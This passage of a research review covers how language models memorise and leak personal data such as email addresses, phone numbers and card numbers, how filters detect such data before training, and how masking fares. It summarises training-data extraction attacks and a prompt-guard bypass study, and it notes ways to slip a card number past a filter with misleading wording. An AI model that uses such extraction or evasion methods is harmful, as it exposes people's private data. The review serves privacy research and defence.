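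Repetition mattered even more, as it did for phone numbers. The next table combines all 63 runs.

| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The share hardly changes until an address occurs more than a dozen times, then climbs steeply. Email addresses often occur that many times because a signature gets copied into every reply.

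### The case that most of these are guesses

Some of those 374 addresses may be guesses based on the common pattern of first name, dot, last name, as Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that guesses of this kind explain most of what earlier studies called memorisation. They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion weights, on names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. For each item, they measured how much of the answer the prompt already contained. This overlap is roughly the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. If a prompt contains the fax number 202 555 0144 and the answer is the phone number 202 555 0143, the two share the first nine of ten digits, so the overlap is 0.9.

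Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.1%) and 118 phone numbers (0.2%). On average, the prompts already contained 90% of the answer for the correct email addresses and 85% for the correct phone numbers, compared with 50% and 18% for the items the model got wrong. When the researchers counted only prompts that contained less than half of the answer, almost no correct answers remained in any language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number in the prompt.

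Researchers also asked the models for people's email addresses by name. About 0.06% of these attempts succeeded, and about 80% of the addresses recovered were at common public providers, mainly Gmail, where the address was often the person's name. The models could also complete personal data that was not in their training data if the prompt contained enough clues.

One result from Luo and colleagues is harder to dismiss. When they asked for lists of contact details without naming anyone, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. They call this negligible because the hit rate was below 0.3% and many of the outputs were generic, such as addresses beginning with "info". The hit rate implies that the model generated around 740,000 phone numbers, so some of the 2,074 could be coincidences, and the paper has no comparison that would show how many.

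In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026), however, Nazare, Profico and colleagues gave seven models the 200 tokens that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on web pages from the Pile. GPT-J completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. When the researchers translated the same passages into French, GPT-J still wrote a phone number in about half of its answers, but only 18 were correct.

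If the English prompts had contained enough clues to reveal the numbers, the French prompts should have too, since a faithful translation keeps the digits. GPT-J seems to have needed the original wording, which suggests memorisation. GPT-J was trained mostly on English, so it may also be worse at using clues in French. But rewording the prompts in English similarly reduced the number of email addresses extracted, to about a quarter to a third of the original number across the seven models.

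Nazare and colleagues also tested newer models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The Llama model with 3 billion weights completed 329 of the email addresses and 388 of the phone numbers in English. Translation reduced its score much less than GPT-J's, and it still got 195 email addresses and 111 phone numbers right in French. This may mean that multilingual models connect a memorised number with the meaning of the surrounding text as well as its wording. But the model could equally have guessed some of the email addresses it got right in French from people's names, which don't change in translation. The companies behind these models also haven't confirmed training them on the passages.

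These studies show that models memorise some real personal data, mostly data that occurs many times in the training set. They don't show what share of the correct email addresses the models guessed rather than memorised. The studies used different models, datasets and amounts of preceding text, so a figure of 20% in one doesn't contradict 1% in another.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

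*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could settle much of this. It measures how often a model would have got the answer right without having been trained on it.

1. Choose the passages to test, which are known or suspected to be in the training data.
2. Collect a number N of control passages that the model can't have seen, from the same kind of source and in the same format and length.
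3. Decide in advance how often the test may wrongly call an unseen passage memorised, for example 1% of the time.
4. Run the same extraction method on every passage and record a score, such as the probability that the model gives to the real ending.
5. For each tested passage, calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

6. Call the passage memorised only if p is no larger than the rate chosen in step 3.

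With 999 controls and a limit of 1%, a passage counts as memorised if at most nine controls score as high as it does. If the model had never seen the passage, its score would come from the same distribution as the controls' scores. It would then be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 1,000 scores, and would reach the top ten only 1% of the time.

The limit applies to each passage separately, so testing 10,000 unseen passages at 1% should produce about 100 false alarms. A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, because a different prompt might have made the model reproduce it. The method also depends on controls that are unseen and similar to the passages being tested.

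Researchers compared how often OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced Wikipedia text from before and after its training data ended. They used 5,000 passages from entries dated before the cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, giving the model 50 tokens of each and asking for the next 10. It reproduced those 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, which earlier studies would have reported as the extraction rate, and for 1.84% of the unseen passages. The second rate is 24% of the first, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were the kind of match that the model also produces for text it has never seen. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

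The test also accounts for prompts that give the answer away. If the prompts for the controls give away just as much, the controls score just as high and the test provides no evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues show this with an extreme case, asking a model to repeat a passage back to them. It repeats seen and unseen passages equally well, so its success isn't evidence of memorisation. Researchers could therefore keep items whose prompts contain a clue and subtract the correct guesses, estimated from the controls, rather than discard every such item as Luo and colleagues do.

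Cooper and colleagues tested encyclopedia entries and books, not personal data, but their method is easy to apply to it. A model that never saw a particular randomly generated nine-digit account number has a one in a billion chance of writing it, so a set of unseen numbers would almost certainly produce no matches. One exact match is then strong evidence of memorisation, provided the prompt contains neither the number nor one very like it. The length of text needed depends on how predictable it is, so nine random digits are enough even though ten tokens of ordinary prose can be too few to prove anything.

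A model can sometimes produce a correct email address by guessing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model completes 20% of the addresses in its training data and 15% of comparable addresses of people who don't appear in that data. Three quarters of its correct answers on the training addresses could then be guesses. Subramani and colleagues have no such control group, so their 42 correct email addresses might include many guesses or few. Their handful of correct phone numbers may be better evidence of memorisation, since even with the right area code a model would still have to guess seven digits. The exposure metric uses the same comparison, but researchers who plant secrets can generate as many perfect controls as they like.

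### Memorised, extractable or just guessed

A model can memorise a passage without anyone being able to extract it. If the model writes a given string with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model gives one customer's 16-digit card number a probability of one in a million. That is ten billion times the probability of guessing the number at random, so the model has clearly memorised something. But an attacker would need about three million tries for a 95% chance of seeing the number, and would then have to recognise it among millions of wrong ones.

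Cooper and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in books. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. They suggest using the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the comparison and that someone could also extract with a realistic number of queries. The search method from the canary experiments could find less probable numbers than plain sampling, but it needs access to the model's probabilities.

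Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, think the comparison with unseen text measures the wrong risk. They are concerned with whether a model outputs a protected string, even one it could have produced without training on it. A model meets their standard at level b if even the best attacker needs an average of at least 2ᵇ queries to get any protected string. The card number in the example above would take about a million queries by plain sampling, which corresponds to a level of about 20. They also point out that differential privacy limits how much training on a record can raise the probability of an output, so a probability that was already high stays high.

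Makhlouf and colleagues count a private email address given to a stranger as a leak whether the chatbot memorised it or worked it out, because the distinction makes no difference to the person whose address it is. It matters a lot to a company deciding how to respond, because removing an address from the training data can stop a model from memorising it but not from combining a name with a common address pattern. A guessed address also tells the stranger less, since anyone who knows the name and the pattern could make the same guess.

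### What is known about newer chatbots

Most of the detailed measurements come from old, small models. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023, and the versions tested had at most 7 billion weights. Their training data, the Pile, contains millions of email addresses, including those in the Enron emails. Researchers keep using these models because their training data is public, which is no longer true of most leading models. One newer open model family, OLMo, was trained on a dataset whose makers had already filtered out some personal data.

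The old results could overstate or understate how much personal data can be extracted from today's chatbots. These chatbots are much larger, and larger models memorise more. They also learn from far more text, and many developers now remove duplicates, mask personal data and train the finished chatbot to refuse requests for it. The ChatGPT study is a reason not to rely on refusals alone.

Few published tests cover recent chatbots, and those give little detail about personal data. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could still be made to break down into unrelated text, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept to its task. The researchers didn't try to extract training data because they considered it too expensive, citing Nasr and colleagues' finding that only 0.35% of the tokens Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote after breaking down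 were copied from training data. Outside testers also have less information than before. Liu and colleagues note that neither GPT-5 nor Anthropic's Claude gives users token probabilities, so a tester has to estimate them by repeating the same prompt many times.

None of these studies reports a verified payment card number from a commercial chatbot. Researchers have recovered two real card numbers, both in the Enron experiment, where each model had learned from one person's email. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers have hardly looked. The ChatGPT researchers searched for phone and fax numbers and for email and postal addresses. They also used a language model to flag other sensitive content, but it may have missed card numbers. The bitcoin address shows that a commercial chatbot can reproduce a long random string.

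### When EU privacy law covers a model

In the European Union, the likelihood of extraction also has legal consequences, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a trained model does not automatically fall outside the GDPR just because its weights are numbers.

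Under the Opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators decide case by case and have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the model isn't anonymous, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, and the GDPR's rights of access and erasure can apply to the model itself.

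The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but sets no number. A memorised string that would take longer than the age of the universe to sample should qualify. The likelihood would be hard to call insignificant if an attack that costs $200 produces 10,000 passages. Developers can't prove much with a simple completion test, because ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of passages it was known to have memorised. It is less clear whether correct guesses count. The second condition concerns whether someone can obtain the data through queries, which could include an address the model worked out from a name.

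The definition of personal data has become less strict since then. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data about a person isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. That depends on whether the holder has reasonable means to identify the person. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR. This should make little difference to a name with a phone number, which identifies someone to almost anybody. It might matter for a card number alone, because the bank can connect it to a customer and most other people can't.

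## How well filters find personal data before training

A model cannot memorise a card number if the developer removes every copy of it from the training text. Filtering is therefore the most direct protection against extraction from the weights, provided that the filter finds the number. Researchers measure filters by recall, the share of real items that a filter catches, and precision, the share of its catches that are real. A program that masked every digit would catch all card numbers written in digits, but its precision would be close to zero because it would also mask dates and prices.

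### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filters look for text of a certain shape. They use regular expressions, short formulas that describe a pattern of characters, and add some rules. For card numbers, such a filter might work like this:

1. Find 16 digits in a row, with or without spaces or hyphens between them.
2. Drop the match if another digit comes directly before or after it, since it is then part of a longer number.
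3. Run the Luhn check and drop numbers that fail.
4. Look at the words nearby. "Card" supports the match, and "order number" counts against it.
5. Replace what is left with a placeholder such as "[card number]".

The Luhn check removes about nine in ten random strings, but that isn't enough when real card numbers are rare. Suppose a dataset contains ten million 16-digit strings, of which 10,000 are card numbers and the rest are order numbers and tracking codes. About 999,000 of the order numbers and tracking codes would pass the check by chance. The filter would then have about 1,009,000 matches, of which only about 1% would be real card numbers.

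Checking nearby words makes a filter more precise, but it then misses card numbers that have no label nearby. A filter that requires numbers to pass the Luhn check can also miss a card number if the customer mistypes one digit, which leaves fifteen correct digits in the text. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from Cisco that relies on the wording instead of the Luhn check. By the paper's rules, it should flag "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456", which fails the check, and ignore "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", which passes.

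Phone numbers are harder to detect than card numbers because they have no check digit. Subramani and colleagues wrote rules that check whether a US area code exists, drop placeholders such as 123-456-7890, and look for signs of a part number or ISBN nearby. Their detector can still flag "MAXINT=2147483647", a line of computer code, because the number has ten digits and starts with a Dallas area code.

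Pattern filters can't detect names that aren't on a list. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a test of one such filter on 100 documents containing 900 personal details. The filter caught 800, including the names of the people the documents were about, which it had been given in advance. It missed all 100 names of those people's references, such as "Greta Fontaine".

The second kind of filter adds a named-entity recogniser, a model trained on labelled text to identify the names of people, places and organisations from context. The best-known example is Presidio, an open-source tool originally developed by Microsoft that combines a recogniser with patterns and rules. Presidio caught all 900 details in the same test, but it took a median of 38 milliseconds per document, compared with 0.2 for the patterns. At those speeds, one machine would take 14 months to process a billion such documents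 with Presidio and a little over two days with the patterns. The designs with a recogniser also needed a list of exceptions to avoid masking the words "pallet jack".

A perfect score on 100 documents is weak evidence of how well a filter will work on the web. According to *PIIBench* (2026), rule-based systems such as Presidio can handle card numbers but fail on names in free text and usernames in log files. Acharya and Shrestha (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking*, used a public benchmark with a much wider range of personal details. A set of patterns found only 12.6% of these details, and a small recogniser found 6.0%.

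The third kind is a classifier trained specifically to detect personal data. A recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI built it. The company first trained a small language model to predict the next token, as it would for a chatbot. It then replaced the model's last layer so that the model labels each token instead of predicting the next one, and let the model use the words after a token as well as those before it. Finally, it trained the model on text with labelled personal data.

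Privacy Filter has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers (including card numbers), and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, inside or end of an item, or as a whole item. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. The model gives every token a probability for each label.

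Choosing the most probable label for each token separately could produce invalid sequences, such as an item that ends without having begun. A second step therefore looks for the best valid sequence of labels for the whole text. This makes the filter less likely to mask the first twelve digits of a card number and leave the last four. Users can adjust this step to catch more items with more false alarms, or fewer of both.

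Classifiers need more computation than pattern matching. Subramani and colleagues call model-based tools infeasibly slow for pre-training data, which makes sense for a university but seems too pessimistic for a large company. Hsu and Berlin measured about 6 chat conversations per second for Privacy Filter on one graphics processor, and about 60 for their own detector. At those speeds, one processor would take five years to check a billion conversations with Privacy Filter, or 194 days with Hsu and Berlin's detector. A thousand processors could finish the job with Privacy Filter in about two days.

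### What developers say they remove

A Stanford HAI brief on privacy notes that personal data inevitably ends up in training sets unless developers make an effort to remove it. Few developers publish enough detail for anyone to judge that effort. OpenAI says it masks personal data in its training text. De Bourcy and colleagues list preparing training data among the uses of Privacy Filter, and mention an internal version that distinguishes private addresses from public ones. They don't say whether OpenAI uses either version on its own training data, or how much personal data gets through.

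Open datasets are easier to examine. The Dolma team, whose dataset is behind the OLMo models, filtered out personal data with a set of patterns called WIMBD. These patterns cover email addresses, US phone numbers and IP addresses, so that step would not have targeted card numbers. Subramani and colleagues tested the same patterns on the Pile. Hardly any of the strings flagged as phone numbers were real, and the patterns missed US numbers written with the country code. Dolma's filter therefore probably masked a lot of harmless digits and missed some real phone numbers.

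Other datasets have been filtered even less for personal data. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, consists of 12.8 billion images from the web with their captions. Its makers removed sexual and toxic content and supplied a tool that blurs faces by default, but they did not search the text for personal data. They acknowledged that sensitive data very likely remained and said the dataset was for research. By 2025, users had downloaded DataComp's datasets about 2.2 million times.

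### The CommonPool audit

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked how much personal data remained. They extracted any visible text from a random sample of 12.8 million images, 0.1% of the total. They then ran Presidio on that text and on the captions, searched for words such as "passport", and reviewed the results manually.

Hong and colleagues found pictures of credit cards showing the number, the holder's name and the security code, as well as passports, driving licences, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. Nobody knows how many of these CommonPool contains. Presidio flagged possible financial identifiers in about 1,800 captions and 1,200 images, but many of these detections were false because it often mistakes random digits for account numbers. Some captions also advertised ways to generate or buy card numbers, next to pictures of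 fake cards.

The researchers did count the résumés and faces they had confirmed by hand. The last column of this table shows each count scaled up to the full dataset.

| What they counted | In the sample | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded images with résumé-related words | 3,634 of 12.8 million | 3.6 million |
| Legible résumés that weren't clearly fake | 805 of 12.8 million | 805,000 |
| Résumés matched to a person online | 168 of 12.8 million | 168,000 |
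| Images where only a second detector found a face | 1,445 of 100,000 | 185 million |
| The same, with a real human face | 854 of 100,000 | 109 million |

The keyword search alone would have given a count of 3.6 million résumés, more than twenty times the number that Hong and colleagues estimated could be tied to real people. Allowing for sampling error, they put that number between 136,000 and 200,000. The 168 résumés they matched to real people in their sample are an undercount of the genuine ones, because people with a private profile or no profile were left out.

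The face figures are a better test of a filter, because the blurring tool was meant to find faces. CommonPool's makers had measured the tool's recall at 90.5%. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the blurring tool had found none. The researchers sorted these by hand into 854 with human faces, 357 with drawings and 234 with no face. They estimate from the 854 that the tool missed human faces in 100 to 119 million images across the dataset. There must be others that both detectors missed. Most of the 854 images showed only small faces, under 400 square pixels, which would be hard to recognise, but 52 came with a name and 48 showed children.

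Blurring a face also does little to protect someone whose name is in the caption. The researchers confirmed 142 examples that gave someone's full name along with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 included a face. The tool would have blurred the face in 119 of them by default, but left the names and sensitive details in the captions.

CommonPool is for training image models, and its makers didn't filter text for card numbers, so the audit can't show how many a good text filter would miss. But CommonPool drew its images from Common Crawl, which many text datasets also use, so those datasets probably contain card numbers too before filtering.

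### Privacy Filter's test results

Privacy Filter's main test used PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of artificial texts in six languages. De Bourcy and colleagues report 98.0% recall and 94.0% precision. When they reviewed the apparent false alarms, they found about 10,000 items that the benchmark's makers had missed when labeling. Excluding these raised precision to 96.8%.

The 98% figure is an average over all kinds of personal data, and it counts tokens, so if the filter masks most of a long number, most of its tokens still count as caught. De Bourcy and colleagues also give recall by language, which ranges from 93.7% for Dutch to 96.9% for French and averages about 96%. These figures seem to count complete items, because the scores that combine precision and recall match the item-level result for the whole benchmark. A user who needs whole card numbers masked should therefore expect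 recall nearer 96% on this kind of text.

Recall also depended heavily on the text around the item. In one test, the researchers put a short English sentence, such as "This is my home landline number", before the number, then moved it after the number or left it out.

| Type of data | Description first | Description after | Item alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers, including cards | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
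| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Names | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Passwords and keys | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

A filter can recognize an email address by its format, but a phone number without a description is hard to tell apart from other numbers. The filter detects card numbers fairly well without a description, though it still misses about one account number in five. Text from the web often separates numbers from their descriptions. In a leaked spreadsheet, for example, the word "card" may appear once at the top of a column with thousands of numbers under it.

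In another test, a user announced that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later in the conversation. The filter caught fewer of these numbers the further apart the two messages were. This is partly because the model is designed to relate a token, at each layer, only to the 128 tokens on either side. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that it also saw too few such examples in training.

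Unusual formats caused more misses. Across all types of data, recall was 81.2% when line breaks split the item, 67.4% when the text spelled out digits as words, and 63.1% when it contained odd spacing. The filter still found 97.6% of email and web addresses that were deliberately disguised with "[at]" or "[dot]". Spelled-out digits are common in transcripts of phone calls, which a company might well use for fine-tuning. A filter that looks for 16 digits would miss all card numbers written this way.

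A misleading description also lowered recall, to 68.7%. One example described a gift card number as a "dice-roll sequence". Few people would write that way by accident, but someone could do it deliberately to get a card number past a filter.

The filter did worse in languages that were rare in or missing from its training data. The next table shows recall in two more tests on artificial text.

| Language | General text | Description first |
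|---|---|---|
| English | – | 95.6% |
| Portuguese | 93.1% | 76.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 92.1% | 78.6% |
| Indonesian | 89.7% | 71.8% |
| Russian | 89.0% | 79.3% |
| Hindi | 88.9% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Turkish | 88.3% | 71.5% |
| Urdu | 87.7% | 75.9% |
| Bengali | 87.5% | 74.1% |
| Japanese | 86.6% | 75.8% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 85.6% | 71.9% |
| Western Punjabi | 85.3% | – |
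| Hausa | 80.1% | – |

The English figure of 95.6% is hard to reconcile with the 86.3% in the previous table, since both seem to come from the same 1,181 sentences. One may be based on tokens and the other on complete items. The gap between English and the other languages in the second column is still large.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) describes an outside test on 100 artificial examples that came with the software. Recall was 62.7% and precision was 61.9%. Dates caused the most false alarms, and non-English addresses caused the most misses. A hundred examples built from seven templates can't establish how accurate the filter is, but a user who had seen only the 98% figure would not have expected scores this low.

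De Bourcy and colleagues describe the filter as one layer of protection and warn that it guarantees neither anonymity nor compliance with the law. They recommend that users first test it on their own text and keep human reviewers for sensitive areas such as medicine and finance. On a set of medical and legal questions whose makers had labelled only details about the person asking, further training on a tenth of the available examples raised recall from 79.5% to 96.0% and precision from 41.4% to 96.3%.

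### Card numbers, and who decides what counts

Privacy Filter's results don't separate card numbers from other account numbers. Hsu and Berlin tested their own detector and two others on card numbers specifically. They set each detector to give a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured its recall on two public benchmarks.

| Detector | AI4Privacy | Nemotron |
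|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin's | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 68.5% | 99.7% |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | 56.8% | 97.5% |

On Nemotron, all three detectors look nearly perfect, though NVIDIA GLiNER had an advantage because NVIDIA had trained it on other examples from the same collection. On AI4Privacy, NVIDIA GLiNER misses about three in ten card numbers, and Fastino's detector misses more than four in ten. In one German sentence from AI4Privacy, NVIDIA GLiNER labelled a 16-digit card number as a tax number, and Fastino's detector labelled it as a phone number. The wrong label does no harm if a developer's filter removes everything it flags, but a filter that removes card numbers and keeps phone numbers would leave a card number labelled as a phone number in the training data.

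These scores use labels that Hsu and Berlin produced with help from GPT-5 Mini, because they disagreed with many of the original ones. For example, AI4Privacy's makers had labelled "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, although nothing in it mentions a passport. On the same output, Hsu and Berlin's detector has a recall for US Social Security numbers of 92.3% by the new labels and 23.7% by the old ones. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed labels and agreed with the new ones only about 70% of the time.

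Labels can also be wrong. Acharya and Shrestha ran a few patterns over a related AI4Privacy dataset and found 1,150 items that its makers had failed to mask, including 558 email addresses and 198 phone numbers. So a recall figure means little without the benchmark it came from, and a difference of one or two percentage points between filters may only reflect how the data was labelled.

### What the percentages mean in a large dataset

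Even a good filter leaves many items behind in a large dataset. If the training text contains N card numbers and the filter has recall r, the number that it misses is

missed = N × (1 − r)

A filter with 98% recall would miss 20,000 of a million card numbers (1,000,000 × 0.02). No test has measured 98% recall for card numbers on ordinary web text. The filter would miss 3,000 at 99.7%, the highest figure in Hsu and Berlin's tests, and 203,000 at 79.7%, Privacy Filter's result for account numbers without a description.

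Models memorise repeated text far more readily, so the harm that missed numbers can do depends partly on whether the filter misses many copies of the same number. If a card number occurs 50 times, with different text around each copy, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, it will miss one copy on average. The chance that it catches all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The number will therefore probably still be in the training data, but with far fewer copies.

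A filter gives the same result every time it processes the same text, so if a leaked file appears 50 times in the training data, the filter catches either all 50 copies or none. Over many such files, a recall of 98% would leave every copy of 2% of the card numbers in the data. Removing duplicate documents before filtering helps in these cases.

Filters with low precision also flag a lot of text that isn't personal data. Subramani and colleagues ran their phone number detector over the whole Pile and got 1,275,862 detections. They used a sample they had checked by hand to estimate how many were real phone numbers.

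| Type of data | Detections | Estimated real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

Masking every detection in the phone number row would remove about 278,000 phone numbers and almost a million harmless strings. These are rough estimates because the researchers checked only 250 detections of each type. They didn't measure recall, which would have required reading whole documents to look for phone numbers the detector missed.

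The harm from a million false alarms depends on whether the developer masks the detected text or deletes the whole document. If each false alarm covers about ten tokens, masking them would affect ten million of the Pile's 383 billion tokens, less than 0.003%. Most of the damage would be to text full of numbers, such as computer code and product catalogues, where changing a few digits can make a line wrong. Deleting every document that contains a detection would remove far more text, because a single false alarm could eliminate a whole manual or research paper. A developer who masks phone and card numbers can therefore accept many false alarms in return for better recall.

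### Public or private

Some filtering decisions depend on information that isn't in the text. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number, on a military document, to a social media account under the same name as the person on the document. That person may have posted it deliberately, but CommonPool's copy came from a separate image-hosting site, where a stolen document would have looked the same. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

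About 0.4% of CommonPool's links lead to sites that now ask visitors to log in. The dataset doesn't show whether they did so when the images were collected. This matters in California, whose privacy law exempts information that a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made public. Hong and colleagues argue that companies can't reasonably believe this about billions of automatically collected items. The GDPR has no general exemption for public data.

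Filters differ in how they treat business phone numbers. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to mask phone numbers only if they belong to private individuals, which should preserve a company's helpline. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags both kinds and leaves the choice to the user. Neither approach settles the case of a plumber whose business number is also the family's home number. Benchmarks haven't helped much either. According to *REDACT* (2026), no earlier public benchmark recorded whether a piece of personal data was really disclosed, only hypothetical, or already partly hidden.

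### Identifying people from redacted text

Removing names and numbers doesn't always make a text anonymous, because ordinary facts can identify someone in combination. Consider a post by an unnamed bridge engineer who mentions living in a city of 500,000 people, attending a certain university and graduating in 2009. Assume that one resident in 1,000 is a bridge engineer, one in 50 went to that university and one in 40 graduated that year. If these facts are independent, the expected number of residents who fit all three by chance is

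500,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 0.25

So the writer is probably the only match. Real facts aren't independent. For example, a local university would have many more graduates in the city, but one or two more details would usually make up for that. Most filters don't treat any of these details as personal data, and a phrase like "bridge engineer" is harmless on its own.

Hong and colleagues accepted a match between a résumé and an online profile only if the name and at least three other facts agreed, such as job title, city, graduation year or university. A filter that removed the name, phone number and email address would have left most of those facts, and anyone could search for them on a professional networking site. The researchers didn't try to identify people without using names, so their study doesn't show how often that would work.

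Pictures raise the same problem. Hong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with blurred faces could still be identified, for example from their hair or posture, or by comparison with other photos. CommonPool's makers found that models trained on blurred images could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. For text, Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Xin and colleagues write that removing personal details gives a "false sense of privacy".

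An attacker can also use a redacted text to extract the missing details from a model trained on the original, as in Furukawa and Oprea's fine-tuning experiment. A developer can prevent this by training only on the filtered copy, unless an earlier model was already trained on the full version.

Better detectors could miss fewer card numbers, since a card number is a definite string that someone can label and a program can learn to find. Identifying facts are harder to remove reliably, because whether a detail identifies the writer depends on what else an attacker can look up about them, and that changes whenever someone updates an online profile. Masking every job, city and date would catch more of these facts, but it would also remove much of what a model is supposed to learn from the text.

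## What models still reveal after their training data is cleaned

To measure how much cleaning the training data helps, researchers train one model on the original data and another on cleaned data, then attack both in the same way.

### Removing duplicates and masking personal data

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on European human rights cases, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They had each model write about 4 million tokens without a prompt and counted the personal details that also occurred in its fine-tuning data, excluding any that the original GPT-2 also produced.

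A detail that occurred twice as often in the data came out about twice as often. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found a steeper rise in models trained from scratch. Removing duplicate documents should therefore reduce leaks, but only if the copies of a detail are in duplicate documents. Suppose a phone number appears in 40 copies of one web page and in the signature of ten different emails. Removing duplicates would leave 11 documents, one copy of the page and all ten emails. A model that leaks in proportion to the number of copies would then produce the phone number about a fifth as often. The fine-tuned models also leaked some details that occurred only once.

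For the masking test, Lukas and colleagues ran two detectors over the text and replaced any personal details the detectors found with a blank. They also trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much each record can influence the model. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text. At a perplexity of 9, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

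| Test | Original text | Masked text | Differential privacy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details extracted without a prompt | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Missing name recovered from the text around it | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Missing detail picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Perplexity | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

After masking, the 1% result was no better than random guessing among 100 candidates. But the test may have missed some leaks, because the researchers used the same detectors to mask the training text and to check the model's output. Detectors that missed an unusual name in the training text would probably miss it in the output too. Lukas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a detector caught 84% to 93% of personal details after training on labelled examples, and 77% without such training. They conclude that masking can't fully prevent leaks.

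Masking also did less to hide which documents were in the training data, which can be sensitive in itself if the documents are, for example, cancer patients' records. In one test, an attacker trying to tell training sentences from new ones ranked a training sentence above a new one 96% of the time when the model was trained on the original text and 82% of the time when it was trained on masked text. With differential privacy and masking together, the figure fell to about 50%, the same as random guessing.

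In a more recent test, Furukawa and Oprea masked their medical and legal conversations with Presidio, whose default detector Lukas and colleagues had also used. It left nearly half of the mentions of places unmasked and mistook some medication doses for dates of birth. Fine-tuning on the masked conversations barely changed perplexity, which rose from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data. But when users asked for help with text that contained their own details, such as an email to a doctor, the models often wrote placeholders like "PERSON" where a name belonged. Only 64.3% of the medical answers and 84.8% of the legal ones were free of placeholders, compared with 100% for models trained on the original text. The test measured how useful the models were and didn't check how many of the unmasked places an attacker could extract.

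Even perfect masking of fine-tuning data doesn't remove what the original model memorised in pre-training. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) argues that a model fine-tuned on health records isn't anonymous under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, even if it reveals none of those records, because it may still reveal other people's data.

### How one person's data can expose another's

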